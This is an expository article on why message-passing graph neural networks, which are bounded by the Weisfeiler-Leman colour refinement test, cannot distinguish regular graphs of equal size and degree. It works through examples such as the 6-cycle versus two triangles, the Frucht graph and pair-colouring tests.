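# Regular graphs as tests of what graph neural networks can distinguish

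## Graphs, message passing and the colour refinement test

A graph is a set of points called nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. A molecule can be drawn as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a social network is a graph of people and their friendships. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and computes a vector of numbers for every node, or one vector for the whole graph. It uses the result to predict, for example, whether a molecule is toxic or which subject an article belongs to. The common kind works by message passing, repeatedly updating each node's vector from the vectors of the node's neighbours.

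A graph is regular if all its nodes have the same number of neighbours. Unless the nodes carry extra information, a message-passing network gives identical outputs on any two regular graphs with the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbours per node. Researchers who design stronger networks therefore use small regular graphs as test cases. The theory behind these tests is based on colour refinement, an algorithm from the 1960s, and on 2018 theorems that relate neural networks to it.

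### Graphs and their symmetries

Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, define a graph as a pair (V, E), where V is a finite set of nodes and E is a set of edges, each an unordered pair of distinct nodes. The neighbourhood N(v) of a node v is the set of nodes that share an edge with v, and the degree of v is the size of N(v). A graph is regular if all its nodes have the same degree. The path a–b–c is not regular, because its middle node has degree 2 and its ends have degree 1. A triangle is regular of degree 2, as is every longer cycle. Four nodes with all six possible edges between them form a regular graph of degree 3.

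Two graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their nodes maps edges to edges and non-edges to non-edges. For example, on the nodes 1, 2, 3, the graph with edges 1–2 and 2–3 and the graph with edges 1–3 and 3–2 have different edge lists, but they are isomorphic because swapping the names 2 and 3 turns one into the other. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a graph to itself. The path a–b–c has two automorphisms, one that leaves every node in place and one that swaps a and c. The triangle has six, because any reordering of its corners preserves all three edges.

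For small graphs, one can try every matching of the nodes. No known general method runs in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of nodes. According to *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), nobody has proved the problem NP-complete either, which would place it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A neural network that gave isomorphic graphs equal outputs and all other pairs different outputs would solve the isomorphism problem, so it would be rash to expect a fast network to do this. It is more sensible to ask how many pairs of non-isomorphic graphs a given design can separate, meaning give different outputs.

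### One layer of message passing

Write hₜ(v) for the vector of node v after t layers. The starting vector h₀(v) holds whatever the data provide about v, such as the type of an atom; where the data provide nothing, every node starts with the same constant. In the form that Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, use, one layer computes

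hₜ₊₁(v) = UPDATE( hₜ(v), AGGREGATE {{ hₜ(u) : u ∈ N(v) }} )

for every node v at once. The double braces denote a multiset, a collection without order in which the same item may occur several times. AGGREGATE condenses the neighbours' vectors into one, for instance by adding them, and UPDATE combines the result with the node's own vector. Both contain parameters, which training adjusts. After the last layer, number k, a readout combines all node vectors into one vector for the graph:

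h(G) = READOUT {{ hₖ(v) : v ∈ V }}

The formulas use multisets so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which a computer stores the nodes. Six nodes can be stored in 720 orders, and the choice of order has no chemical meaning. A network whose output depended on it could classify a molecule as toxic under one numbering and harmless under another. With multisets, renumbering the nodes reorders the node vectors in the same way and leaves the readout unchanged. Whatever the parameters, isomorphic graphs therefore get equal outputs, and any two nodes that an automorphism exchanges get equal vectors.

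A message-passing layer receives the neighbours' vectors but no information about which neighbour each came from, whether two neighbours are adjacent, or whether information that arrives by two routes started at one node or at two. Changing UPDATE and AGGREGATE does not recover any of this. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that a single layer can already approximate any continuous function of a neighbourhood that ignores the neighbours' order. The network is therefore limited by the input to each layer.

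### Colour refinement

How much information survives in those multisets is a question that an older procedure answers exactly. Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test or 1-WL, runs on two graphs in parallel:

1. Give every node a colour according to its label. If there are no labels, give all nodes the same colour.
2. For each node, write down the pair made of its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
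3. Replace every distinct pair by a fresh colour, with one dictionary for both graphs, so that equal pairs get equal colours and different pairs get different ones.
4. Count the nodes of each colour. If the counts of the two graphs differ, stop and declare the graphs non-isomorphic.
5. If the last round did not increase the number of colours, stop without a verdict. Otherwise return to step 2.

The procedure ends after at most as many rounds as the larger graph has nodes.

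The molecules 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane illustrate the colour refinement test. Without its hydrogen atoms, each is a chain of five carbon atoms with a sixth attached, to the second atom of the chain in 2-methylpentane and to the third in 3-methylpentane. Both skeletons have six nodes and five edges, and neither is regular.

| Round | 2-methylpentane | 3-methylpentane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | six nodes of one colour | six nodes of one colour |
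| 1 | three A (one neighbour), two B (two neighbours), one C (three neighbours) | three A, two B, one C |
| 2, former A nodes | two with neighbour C, one with neighbour B | one with neighbour C, two with neighbour B |
| 2, former B nodes | one with neighbours A and B, one with B and C | two with neighbours A and C |
| 2, former C node | neighbours A, A, B | neighbours A, B, B |

Round 1 colours each node by its number of neighbours, and the two skeletons have the same degrees, so their colour counts match. In round 2 the colours also depend on the neighbours' degrees, so the colour counts differ and the test stops. In general, the colour of a node after t rounds encodes a tree of height t rooted at that node. The tree contains the node's neighbours, their neighbours and so on, and it repeats a node whenever a walk returns to it.

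If two graphs have different colour counts after any round, they are not isomorphic. To see why, suppose that an isomorphism matches each node v of one graph with a node v′ of the other. Matched nodes start with the same colour. If all matched nodes still have the same colour after some round, then v and v′ have the same number of neighbours of each colour, because the isomorphism matches their neighbours too. They therefore get the same colour in the next round. Isomorphic graphs thus have equal colour counts in every round.

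Equal colour counts do not prove that two graphs are isomorphic. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) calls such graphs "possibly isomorphic". The test never separates some non-isomorphic pairs, including any two non-isomorphic regular graphs with the same size and degree. The share of graphs that colour refinement cannot identify shrinks exponentially as the number of nodes grows. A test set of random graphs would therefore almost never expose the weakness, so its designers have to look for difficult pairs.

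### Why message passing cannot exceed the test

The formula for a layer resembles step 2 of colour refinement closely enough to prove an upper bound on what message-passing networks can distinguish. A message-passing network separates two graphs only if 1-WL separates them too. Morris and colleagues released a proof in October 2018, as did Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*.

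The proof uses induction over layers to show that two nodes with the same colour after t rounds also have the same vector after t layers, for any parameters.

- At t = 0 this holds by assumption, because nodes with the same initial colour start with the same vector.
- Suppose it holds at t, and let u and v have the same colour after round t + 1. Different pairs get different colours in step 3, so u and v had the same colour after round t, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By the supposition u and v then have the same vector at layer t, and their neighbours have the same multiset of vectors. UPDATE and AGGREGATE receive identical inputs for u and for v, and return identical outputs.

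Morris and colleagues state this for two nodes of one graph. To compare two graphs, one can treat them as a single graph in two pieces, which leaves every node's neighbours unchanged. If both pieces have the same number of nodes of each colour, the readout receives the same multiset of vectors from each and must return the same result.

The argument holds for any vector width, amount of training data or number of layers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains (2026)* concludes that a deeper network cannot exceed the bound, and that only changing what the network operates on can overcome it. Depth still matters below the bound. The two methylpentanes have the same degrees, so on unlabelled skeletons a network with one layer cannot separate them under any parameters, while one with two layers can.

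### Networks that reach the bound

1-WL is an upper bound on what message passing can distinguish, and some popular designs fall well short of it. Xu and colleagues identify injectivity as the requirement for reaching this bound, meaning that different inputs must give different outputs, as in the dictionary of step 3. If AGGREGATE, UPDATE and READOUT are all injective and the network has enough layers, it separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates.

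Neither averaging nor taking the maximum is injective on multisets. Two neighbours with vector a give the same average and maximum as three neighbours with vector a, but a different sum. On a graph without labels, a network that averages or takes maxima therefore gives all nodes the same vector at every layer. Xu and colleagues tested this on Reddit discussion threads, represented as graphs whose nodes all had the same feature. Networks with averaging scored 50.0% on a task with two classes and 20.0% on a task with five, the same as guessing. Their own network, which uses sums, scored 92.4% and 57.5%. A message-passing network can therefore fail to distinguish two graphs because of how it aggregates neighbours' vectors, even when 1-WL can distinguish them.

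Sums work only after a suitable encoding of the vectors. A simple one, for graphs in which no node has more than nine neighbours, is to number the possible colours and to represent colour i by 10ⁱ. Two neighbours of colour 1 and one of colour 2 then add up to 120, and the digits of the sum give back the multiset. Xu and colleagues prove that an encoding with this property exists whenever the features come from a countable set and the neighbourhoods have bounded size. They let a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), learn the encoding. The result is the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, with the layer

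hₜ₊₁(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) · hₜ(v) + Σ hₜ(u) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The number ε keeps the node apart from its neighbours. With ε = 0, a node of colour a whose only neighbour has colour b would produce the same total as a node of colour b whose only neighbour has colour a; any irrational ε prevents such collisions, given the right encoding. In practice it hardly matters. The version with ε fixed at 0 fitted the training data as well as the version that learned ε, and the graphs on which the two differ in power are, in the paper's own words, "somewhat contrived". For the readout, GIN adds up the node vectors of each layer and strings the totals together.

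Morris and colleagues reach the bound with an even simpler layer, which multiplies the node's own vector by one matrix and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. For any given graph, there are matrices with which this layer reproduces the 1-WL colouring exactly (with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the construction takes two layers per round). They require different labels to start as linearly independent vectors, so that no label is a weighted sum of others, and under that condition the plain sum determines the multiset. A lemma of Xu and colleagues, which does not assume this condition, shows that a single matrix and a ReLU, applied to each neighbour before summing, cannot distinguish some multisets. For example, 1 and 3 give the same total as 2 and 2 for every choice of weights.

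### Expressive power

Both theorems concern what an architecture can do with some choice of parameters, as does the standard definition of expressive power. In *Message Passing on the Edge (2025)*, an architecture can distinguish two graphs G and H if some network T of that architecture gives T(G) ≠ T(H). Its expressive power is the set of all non-isomorphic pairs it can distinguish. Equivalently, in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn? (2026)*, a class of functions cannot distinguish a pair if f(G) = f(H) for every f in the class. One architecture is more expressive than another if it distinguishes every pair the other does and at least one more. By this measure, GIN is as expressive as a message-passing network can be, and an averaging network is less expressive.

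A single trained model may separate far fewer pairs of graphs than its architecture can. For example, a GIN whose weights are all zero gives every graph the same output. Rounding can also make different inputs indistinguishable. The encoding by powers of ten works in exact arithmetic, but single precision keeps only about seven significant digits, so 10⁹ + 10 is rounded to 10⁹ and the sum loses a neighbour. Separating more graphs does not guarantee better predictions. On the two-class Reddit task, a classical method that works directly from 1-WL colour counts scored 81.0% against GIN's 92.4%, although no message-passing network separates more graphs than 1-WL does. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the appeal of neural networks to their ability to learn similar vectors for similar neighbourhoods, whereas two 1-WL colours are either equal or different.

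GIN matches 1-WL only in the sense that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The upper bound, however, holds for every setting of the parameters. If a message-passing network returns different outputs for two graphs with equal colour counts, something besides the graphs' structure has affected the output, such as an extra node feature or a rounding error.

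## Why message passing cannot tell regular graphs apart

On a regular graph without labels, colour refinement (1-WL) never separates any nodes. All nodes start with the same colour and have the same number of neighbours, so the first round gives them all the same new colour. Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2022), in *Beyond 1-WL with Local Ego-Network Encodings*, point out that the test stabilises after this one iteration. Message passing never separates more than 1-WL does, so it fails on such graphs too. A direct proof is just as short and also shows what the output can still depend on.

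### One vector for every node

If every node in a regular graph with n nodes of degree d starts with the same vector x₀, all nodes have equal vectors after every layer. The proof is by induction.

- Before the first layer the claim holds by assumption.
- Suppose that every node has the vector xₜ after t layers. Each neighbourhood then supplies the same multiset, d copies of xₜ. AGGREGATE and UPDATE receive identical inputs at every node and return one common vector xₜ₊₁.

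After the last layer, the readout receives n copies of the final vector xₖ. For given parameters and a given x₀, xₖ depends only on the degree d, so the output depends only on n and d. Two regular graphs with the same n and d therefore get the same output under any parameters, regardless of which nodes are adjacent. Nikolentzos, Dasoulas and Vazirgiannis (2019) prove this as a lemma in *k-hop graph neural networks*. They also allow starting vectors that encode each node's degree, and the result still holds because all the degrees are equal.

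Simm, Arany and colleagues (2019) observe in *Expressive Graph Informer Networks* that message passing also gives every node of a regular graph the same prediction, however different the nodes' surroundings. For example, a triangle and a separate 4-cycle together form a seven-node graph in which every node has degree 2, so no message-passing network can predict which nodes lie in the triangle.

### What averaging loses as well

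A network that adds up vectors can at least respond to n and d. Several common designs lose these two numbers too. One of them is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each neighbour's vector by the degrees at both ends of the edge. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, writes its aggregation step as

Σ hₜ(u) / √( deg(v) · deg(u) )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. On a regular graph the square root equals d, so the sum consists of d copies of xₜ/d and comes to xₜ. The degree has cancelled. The layer then multiplies by a matrix W and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, which gives xₜ₊₁ = σ(W xₜ) for every regular graph, whatever its degree. Many implementations count each node among its own neighbours, and then d + 1 copies of xₜ/(d + 1) cancel in the same way. The degree also cancels in the averaging version of GraphSAGE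 and in graph attention networks, which weight the neighbours by coefficients that add up to one.

A mean readout then removes n, because the average of n copies of xₖ is xₖ. With GCN's normalisation, constant features and a mean readout, all regular graphs of degree at least 1 get the same output, including a triangle, a cycle of a thousand nodes and a complete graph of fifty nodes. 1-WL separates these three by their sizes. A sum readout restores n, and Sato notes that when nodes have no features, researchers commonly use an encoding of each node's degree as its initial feature, which restores d. Neither change separates two regular graphs with the same n and d.

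### A 6-cycle and two triangles

The smallest example is a pair of graphs, each with six nodes numbered 1 to 6. One is the 6-cycle, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. The other is two triangles, one on nodes 1, 2 and 3 and one on nodes 4, 5 and 6. Both graphs have six edges, and every node has degree 2.

Suppose every node starts with the number 1, and each layer adds the sum of its neighbours' numbers to each node's number. This is a GIN layer with ε = 0 and no MLP.

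| | 6-cycle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of node 1 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 3 |
| Every node at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Every node after layer 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Every node after layer 2 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Sum over all nodes | 54 | 54 |

An MLP after each layer would change the 3 to another value, but that value would be the same in both columns. A 4-cycle would give 4 × 9 = 36, so this network's output depends on the number of nodes.

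Adding layers does not help message passing tell the 6-cycle from the two triangles. After three layers, information from every node of the 6-cycle has reached every other node, while no information ever passes between the triangles. Yet every node in both graphs has the value 27 after the third layer, and later layers also give every node the same, larger value. *Graph as Point Set* (2024) proves the general result for one cycle of any length and two cycles of half that length. It adds that a list of all shortest-path distances would distinguish the two graphs, since some distances in the second are infinite.

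The failure also occurs when both graphs are connected. The graph K3,3 has two groups of three nodes, and each node is adjacent to all three nodes of the other group. The triangular prism consists of two triangles with an edge between each pair of corresponding corners. Both graphs are connected and regular of degree 3, and Simm and colleagues show that they are the only such graphs with six nodes. With the same sum layers, every node's value goes from 1 to 4 to 16 in both graphs, so each graph's total is 96.

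The limit applies only to regular graphs that have the same degree as well as the same number of nodes. The 6-cycle and K3,3 both have six nodes, but their degrees are 2 and 3, so the sum network separates them, with totals of 54 and 96. *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?* (2020) describes the limit as one on regular graphs "with the same number of nodes", which is too strong if taken literally because it leaves out the degree.

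### Properties that message passing cannot compute

If a network gives equal outputs to two graphs that differ in some property, it gets that property wrong on at least one of them. A single pair that gets equal outputs under every choice of parameters therefore shows that no choice computes the property correctly on all graphs. In each of the two pairs of six-node graphs, the graphs differ in many properties of interest. In the table, the diameter is the greatest distance between two nodes, and a graph is bipartite if its nodes split into two groups such that every edge runs between the groups.

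| Property | 6-cycle | Two triangles | K3,3 | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Number of triangles | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Length of the shortest cycle | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Diameter | 3 | infinite | 2 | 2 |
| Bipartite | yes | no | yes | no |

Nikolentzos and colleagues use 6-node graphs of degree 2 and 3 to prove that standard networks cannot identify connectedness, bipartiteness or the absence of triangles. Two connected 8-node graphs give a fairer example for diameter than the table's diameter row, which compares a finite number with an infinite one. The corners and edges of a cube, the carbon skeleton of the molecule cubane, form a connected graph of degree 3 and diameter 3. An 8-cycle with an extra edge between each pair of opposite nodes is also connected and of degree 3, but its diameter is 2.

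Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, prove that message passing cannot determine several graph properties, including the length of the longest cycle, the total number of cycles, whether two cycles share an edge, and whether the graph contains a clique (a set of nodes all adjacent to one another) of a given size. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, adds that message passing cannot count the induced copies of a connected pattern with three or more nodes, unless the pattern is a star (a centre with leaves attached).

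The exception for stars does not always extend to induced copies. A node with d neighbours is the centre of d(d − 1)/2 paths of three nodes, so the degrees are enough to count all such paths. An induced copy must also lack the edges that the pattern lacks, so the two ends of the path cannot be adjacent. The 6-cycle contains six induced copies and the two triangles contain none, so message passing cannot count them, because it cannot tell these two graphs apart.

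All these results show that a network must fail on some graph, but not how often it fails. For instance, if larger graphs in a dataset tend to contain more triangles, a network can learn to predict the number of triangles quite well from size and degrees.

### The same tree from every node

The induction shows that the vectors agree, and the trees that 1-WL colours encode illustrate why. In these trees, which Jegelka calls computation trees, a node's children are its neighbours. Two nodes with equal trees of height t have equal vectors after t layers.

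For node 1 and height 2, the trees in the example are as follows.

| | Children of node 1 | Their children |
|---|---|---|
| 6-cycle | 2 and 6 | 1 and 3 below 2; 1 and 5 below 6 |
| Two triangles | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 below 2; 1 and 2 below 3 |

The trees differ when their nodes are numbered. In the second tree, node 3 is both a child and a grandchild of node 1, which proves that nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. But a message-passing network does not receive the node numbers. Without them, each tree is a root with two children, each of which has two children. On any regular graph of degree d, the tree below every node branches d ways at every level.

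Unrolling a graph into trees hides its cycles, but it loses nothing if the graph has no cycles. 1-WL therefore separates any two non-isomorphic trees. According to *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, a message-passing network can also do this if it has more layers than the tree's diameter.

The failure can also be stated algebraically. Let A and B be the adjacency matrices of two graphs, with a 1 wherever two nodes are adjacent and a 0 elsewhere. The graphs are isomorphic if DA = BD for some permutation matrix D, which matches each node of one graph with exactly one node of the other. A doubly stochastic matrix, whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1, can instead split a node among several partners. As Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024) recall in *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs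 exactly when some doubly stochastic matrix D satisfies DA = BD. Such graphs are called fractionally isomorphic.

For two regular graphs with the same n and d, we can set every entry of D to 1/n. Each entry of DA is then 1/n times the sum of a column of A, and each entry of BD is 1/n times the sum of a row of B. Both equal d/n, so DA = BD. For example, each node of the 6-cycle corresponds to one sixth of every node of the two triangles.

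### Failure without regularity

Message passing cannot distinguish two regular graphs of the same size and degree, but it also fails on many other pairs. For example, suppose we join the two triangles with an edge from node 3 to node 4, and add an edge between two opposite nodes of the 6-cycle. Neither graph is now regular, since each has two nodes of degree 3 and four of degree 2. In both, a node of degree 3 has one neighbour of degree 3 and two of degree 2, while a node of degree 2 has one neighbour of each kind. Round 1 therefore colours the nodes by degree, and later rounds don't split these groups any further, so the two graphs end up with the same colours.

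*Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (Isaev, Makai and colleagues, 2026) calls a division of the nodes into classes equitable if any two nodes in the same class have equally many neighbours in each class. Colour refinement (1-WL) cannot split the classes of an equitable division any further. It also cannot separate two graphs that have equitable divisions with the same class sizes and the same numbers of neighbours between classes. In a regular graph, the division that puts all nodes in a single class is equitable.

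Sato gives chemical examples of both kinds. Decaprismane and dodecahedrane have the formula C₂₀H₂₀, and their carbon skeletons are regular graphs with 20 nodes of degree 3. Adding the hydrogen atoms makes the graphs irregular, because carbon atoms then have four neighbours and hydrogen atoms have one, but message passing still can't tell the molecules apart, because every carbon atom gains the same neighbour. Decalin and bicyclopentyl, both C₁₀H₁₈, are not regular even without hydrogen. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share an edge, and bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond, so they are larger versions of the 6-cycle with a chord and the two linked triangles. If two such molecules belong to different classes, a message-passing network that starts from the atoms' types and degrees misclassifies at least one of them.

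More than 99% of the ten-node graphs on which 1-WL fails are not regular. To build BREC, a test set of graph pairs, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, ran 1-WL on every ten-node graph, 11.7 million by their count. They found that 83,074 of these, about one in 140, shared their 1-WL result with at least one other graph. Simm and colleagues, who worked through a catalogue of regular graphs, list only 164 with ten nodes and degrees from 3 to 7, and the remaining degrees add only a handful.

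Researchers still have a practical reason to prefer regular graphs as examples. To show that 1-WL cannot distinguish two regular graphs, they only have to check that both have the same number of nodes and the same degree. For irregular graphs, they have to run the test or compare equitable partitions.

### What node and edge features change

The proof assumed equal starting vectors. Suppose instead that node 1 in each graph is an atom of another type and starts with the number 2, while the other five nodes start with 1. After two of the sum layers from before, the nodes of the 6-cycle have the values 12, 11, 11, 10, 10 and 9, and those of the two triangles have 12, 12, 12, 9, 9 and 9. Both sets of values add up to 63, but a network can separate the graphs by applying a suitable nonlinear function before the final sum. Squaring the values, for example, gives totals of 667 and 675. A single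 distinctive edge, such as a double bond, would also work, because the third node of its triangle is adjacent to both ends of the edge, while no node in the 6-cycle is.

Node features help only if they give the network a way to distinguish the two graphs, and varied features do not always do this. Garg and colleagues give the corners of each triangle the features B, C and D, and repeat that sequence around the 6-cycle. In both graphs, every node has one neighbour with each of the other two features, so the network still cannot tell the graphs apart, even though adjacent nodes always have different features.

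Edge features can also fail to help. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* assigns a weight to every edge of the two linked triangles and the 6-cycle with a chord. The link and the chord have weight 5. Each triangle has one edge of weight 3, opposite the link, and two of weight 1, and the weights in the second graph follow the same local pattern. 1-WL cannot separate the two graphs even with these weights. Yet their minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges that connect all the nodes with the smallest total weight, differ in weight. The total is 9 in the linked triangles, where the tree must include the link, and 7 in the 6-cycle with a chord, where an edge of weight 3 can replace the chord. Message passing therefore cannot learn to compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, and the paper proves the same for shortest paths.

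These examples are difficult because they are carefully symmetric. On a typical regular graph, almost any initial information about the nodes is enough to tell them apart. Isaev and colleagues consider a random regular graph on n nodes whose degree lies between some sufficiently large constant and n/2. With a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, colour refinement on this graph gives every node a different colour, whichever division of the nodes into two non-empty classes it starts from. It needs at most 2D + 3 rounds, where D is the diameter. Marking one arbitrary node is therefore enough, and the only obstacle is that all nodes normally start with the same colour. Isaev and colleagues believe that the same is true from degree 3 upwards.

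Giving every node a unique identifier removes the limit. Jegelka reports that a message-passing network with such identifiers, sufficient depth and unlimited width can compute any computable function of a connected graph, including whether it is isomorphic to another. But the identifiers make the output depend on how the nodes are numbered, which the multisets were meant to prevent. Programs for isomorphism testing face the same problem. According to Anastos and colleagues, all the commonly used ones rely on colour refinement and, when it stalls, artificially single out one node. They then have to consider every possible choice of that node.

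### Almost all graphs are easy

How typical is the failure? The standard model for this question is a random graph in which a fair coin decides, for each pair of the n nodes, whether to draw an edge. This makes every graph on the n numbered nodes equally likely. *Logical complexity of graphs* (2010) states two classic theorems about it, both for sufficiently large n:

- Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved that two rounds of colour refinement give every node its own colour with a probability above 1 − n^(−1/7).
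- Babai and Kučera proved that three rounds do so with a probability above 1 − 2^(−cn), for some constant c > 0.

Once every node has a different colour, one more round distinguishes the graph from every graph not isomorphic to it. The first bound improves slowly, since n^(−1/7) is still 0.1 at ten million nodes, while the second improves exponentially.

The number of layers matters even for these easy graphs. A typical random graph contains four nodes w, x, y, z of equal degree such that w–x and y–z are edges but x–y and z–w are not. Replacing the two edges with the two missing ones produces a graph that is not isomorphic to the first, but every node keeps its degree and the degrees of its neighbours. Two rounds of colour refinement therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs, and neither can a network with two layers.

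The theorems do not require each edge to be decided by a fair coin. Isaev and colleagues trace a series of improvements showing that colour refinement still gives every node its own colour when the average degree is only slightly above the natural logarithm of n. Anastos and colleagues start from an arbitrary graph, which may be regular, and show that after on the order of n log n random edges are added and removed, colour refinement tells all nodes apart, again with probability approaching 1.

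Removing one edge from each of two regular graphs can be enough for the test to separate them. Removing an edge from the 6-cycle leaves a path of six nodes, and removing one from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a path of three nodes. Each resulting graph has two nodes of degree 1 and four of degree 2, so round 1 does not separate them. Round 2 does, because the middle node of the three-node path has two neighbours of degree 1 and no node in the six-node path does.

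Random changes do not make colour refinement work on every collection of small graphs. Anastos and colleagues describe a graph made of many separate 3-regular pieces, each with at most ten nodes. If the changes are too sparse, they miss many of the pieces, and colour refinement still fails inside those. Edges in molecules and social networks are also not placed at random, so how often colour refinement fails on real datasets has to be measured and cannot be derived from theorems about random graphs.

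### Why test on worst cases

Regular graphs are thus a vanishing minority, but they are useful for testing claims about expressive power, such as the claim that an architecture can never compute a property, or that a new architecture separates graphs which message passing cannot. An average over typical graphs has almost no bearing on such claims.

Random pairs of ten-node graphs would rarely expose the weakness. 1-WL can confuse two graphs only if both are among the 83,074 from the ten-node search, which happens for about one in 20,000 random pairs. Even then, the two graphs would have to match each other.

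The proof shows that plain message passing cannot separate two regular graphs with equal n and d, whatever its parameters or training. If a modified network separates them in exact arithmetic, the modification must be responsible. Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, remark that graphs are usually hardest to distinguish when their nodes have identical features or none. Leaving out the features makes the test less realistic, but it ensures that a network can pass only by using the graph's structure.

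## Strongly regular graphs and other harder families

A network that separates the 6-cycle from two triangles is more powerful than plain message passing, but this test doesn't measure how much more powerful. Harder pairs of regular graphs share more than their size and degree, and even some tests stronger than 1-WL can't distinguish them. Regularity is a different property from symmetry, so these graphs need not be highly symmetric to be hard to distinguish.

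### Regular does not mean symmetric

Regularity only requires that all nodes have the same degree. In a vertex-transitive graph, the nodes are also interchangeable, because for any two nodes some automorphism maps one to the other. Every vertex-transitive graph is regular, since automorphisms preserve degrees, but some regular graphs have no symmetry at all.

Robert Frucht described such a graph in 1949. It consists of a cycle through nodes 1 to 12 plus the edges 1–8, 2–12, 3–11, 4–6, 5–10 and 7–9. Every node has degree 3, yet the graph's only automorphism leaves every node in place. The proof starts from the graph's three triangles, {12, 1, 2}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, which contain every node except 3, 10 and 11. An automorphism maps triangles to triangles, so it can only permute 3, 10 and 11 among themselves.

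- Node 11 is adjacent to both 3 and 10, which are not adjacent to each other. Node 11 therefore stays in place, and so does its remaining neighbour, 12.
- Nodes 3 and 12 have a second common neighbour besides 11, namely node 2. Nodes 10 and 12 have only node 11 in common. So 3 and 10 cannot swap, and 2 stays in place too.
- The other nodes follow one by one. Node 1 is the last neighbour of 12, node 4 the last neighbour of 3, and node 8 the last neighbour of 1. Node 5 is the common neighbour of 4 and 10, which leaves 6 as the last neighbour of 4, 9 as the last neighbour of 10, and 7 as the only node left.

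The graph has no symmetries, so no two of its twelve nodes have the same position in it. 1-WL still gives them all the same colour because they all have the same degree.

The hexagonal prism, two 6-cycles with an edge between each pair of corresponding nodes, also has twelve nodes of degree 3. It has 24 automorphisms and is vertex-transitive. A message-passing network gives every node of both graphs the same vector. This is the only correct result for the prism, because its nodes are interchangeable, but in the Frucht graph it loses information that a stronger method could recover.

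Symmetry limits a method only when it compares nodes of the same graph. The 6-cycle and the two triangles are both vertex-transitive, but a method may still give them different outputs.

### Tests that colour pairs of nodes

A stronger test can colour tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. The version for pairs starts with three colours for the ordered pairs (x, y), according to whether x and y are the same node, adjacent, or distinct and non-adjacent. Each round then computes

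c′(x, y) = HASH( c(x, y), {{ ( c(x, w), c(w, y) ) : w ∈ V }} )

where HASH gives different inputs different colours. For every third node w, the test records the colour of the pair (x, w) together with the colour of the pair (w, y). Two graphs count as separated once they have different numbers of pairs of some colour.

One round of the pair test distinguishes the 6-cycle from the two triangles. If x and y are adjacent nodes of a triangle, the third node contributes the entry (adjacent, adjacent), which no adjacent pair in the 6-cycle has. The same difference separates K3,3 from the triangular prism. The argument about the Frucht graph used only adjacency and common neighbours, which the pair test also captures, so the test eventually gives each of the twelve nodes a different colour.

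This test has two names, because there are two ways to extend colour refinement to tuples of k nodes. *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2023) sets the two formulas side by side. Both replace the nodes of a tuple, one position at a time, by a node w. The "folklore" version, k-FWL, keeps the k resulting colours for each w together. The "oblivious" version collects the colours for each position in a separate multiset. For pairs, it computes

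c′(x, y) = HASH( c(x, y), {{ c(w, y) : w ∈ V }}, {{ c(x, w) : w ∈ V }} )

and thereby loses track of whether one and the same w is adjacent to both x and y. On a regular graph with n nodes of degree d, each of the two multisets contains one "same", d "adjacent" and n − 1 − d "non-adjacent", whichever pair one starts from. The colours never change, so on regular graphs the oblivious pair test is as weak as 1-WL.

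The two also have equal power on all other graphs. *Towards Dynamic Graph Neural Networks with Provably High-Order Expressive Power* (2024) credits Grohe with this result and with a similar one for larger tuples. For k ≥ 2, the oblivious test on tuples of k + 1 nodes has the same power as the folklore test on tuples of k nodes. Papers on graph learning usually reserve the name k-WL for the oblivious version. Cai, Fürer and Immerman studied the folklore version. It got that name only recently, according to *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022), and many mathematicians simply call it k-WL.

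| Test | Usual name in graph learning | Folklore name | Name in much of the mathematical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours single nodes | 1-WL, equal in power to 2-WL | – | 1-WL |
| Colours pairs, with joint replacement | 3-WL | 2-FWL | 2-WL |
| Colours triples, with joint replacement | 4-WL | 3-FWL | 3-WL |

Under the naming convention used in graph learning, 3-WL distinguishes the same graphs as the pair test. Yang (2026) points out in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* that this equivalence covers only the final verdict, not the colours in each round. The folklore form of 3-WL also uses less memory than the oblivious form. For a graph with 100 nodes, it stores 10,000 pair colours, while the oblivious form stores a million triple colours.

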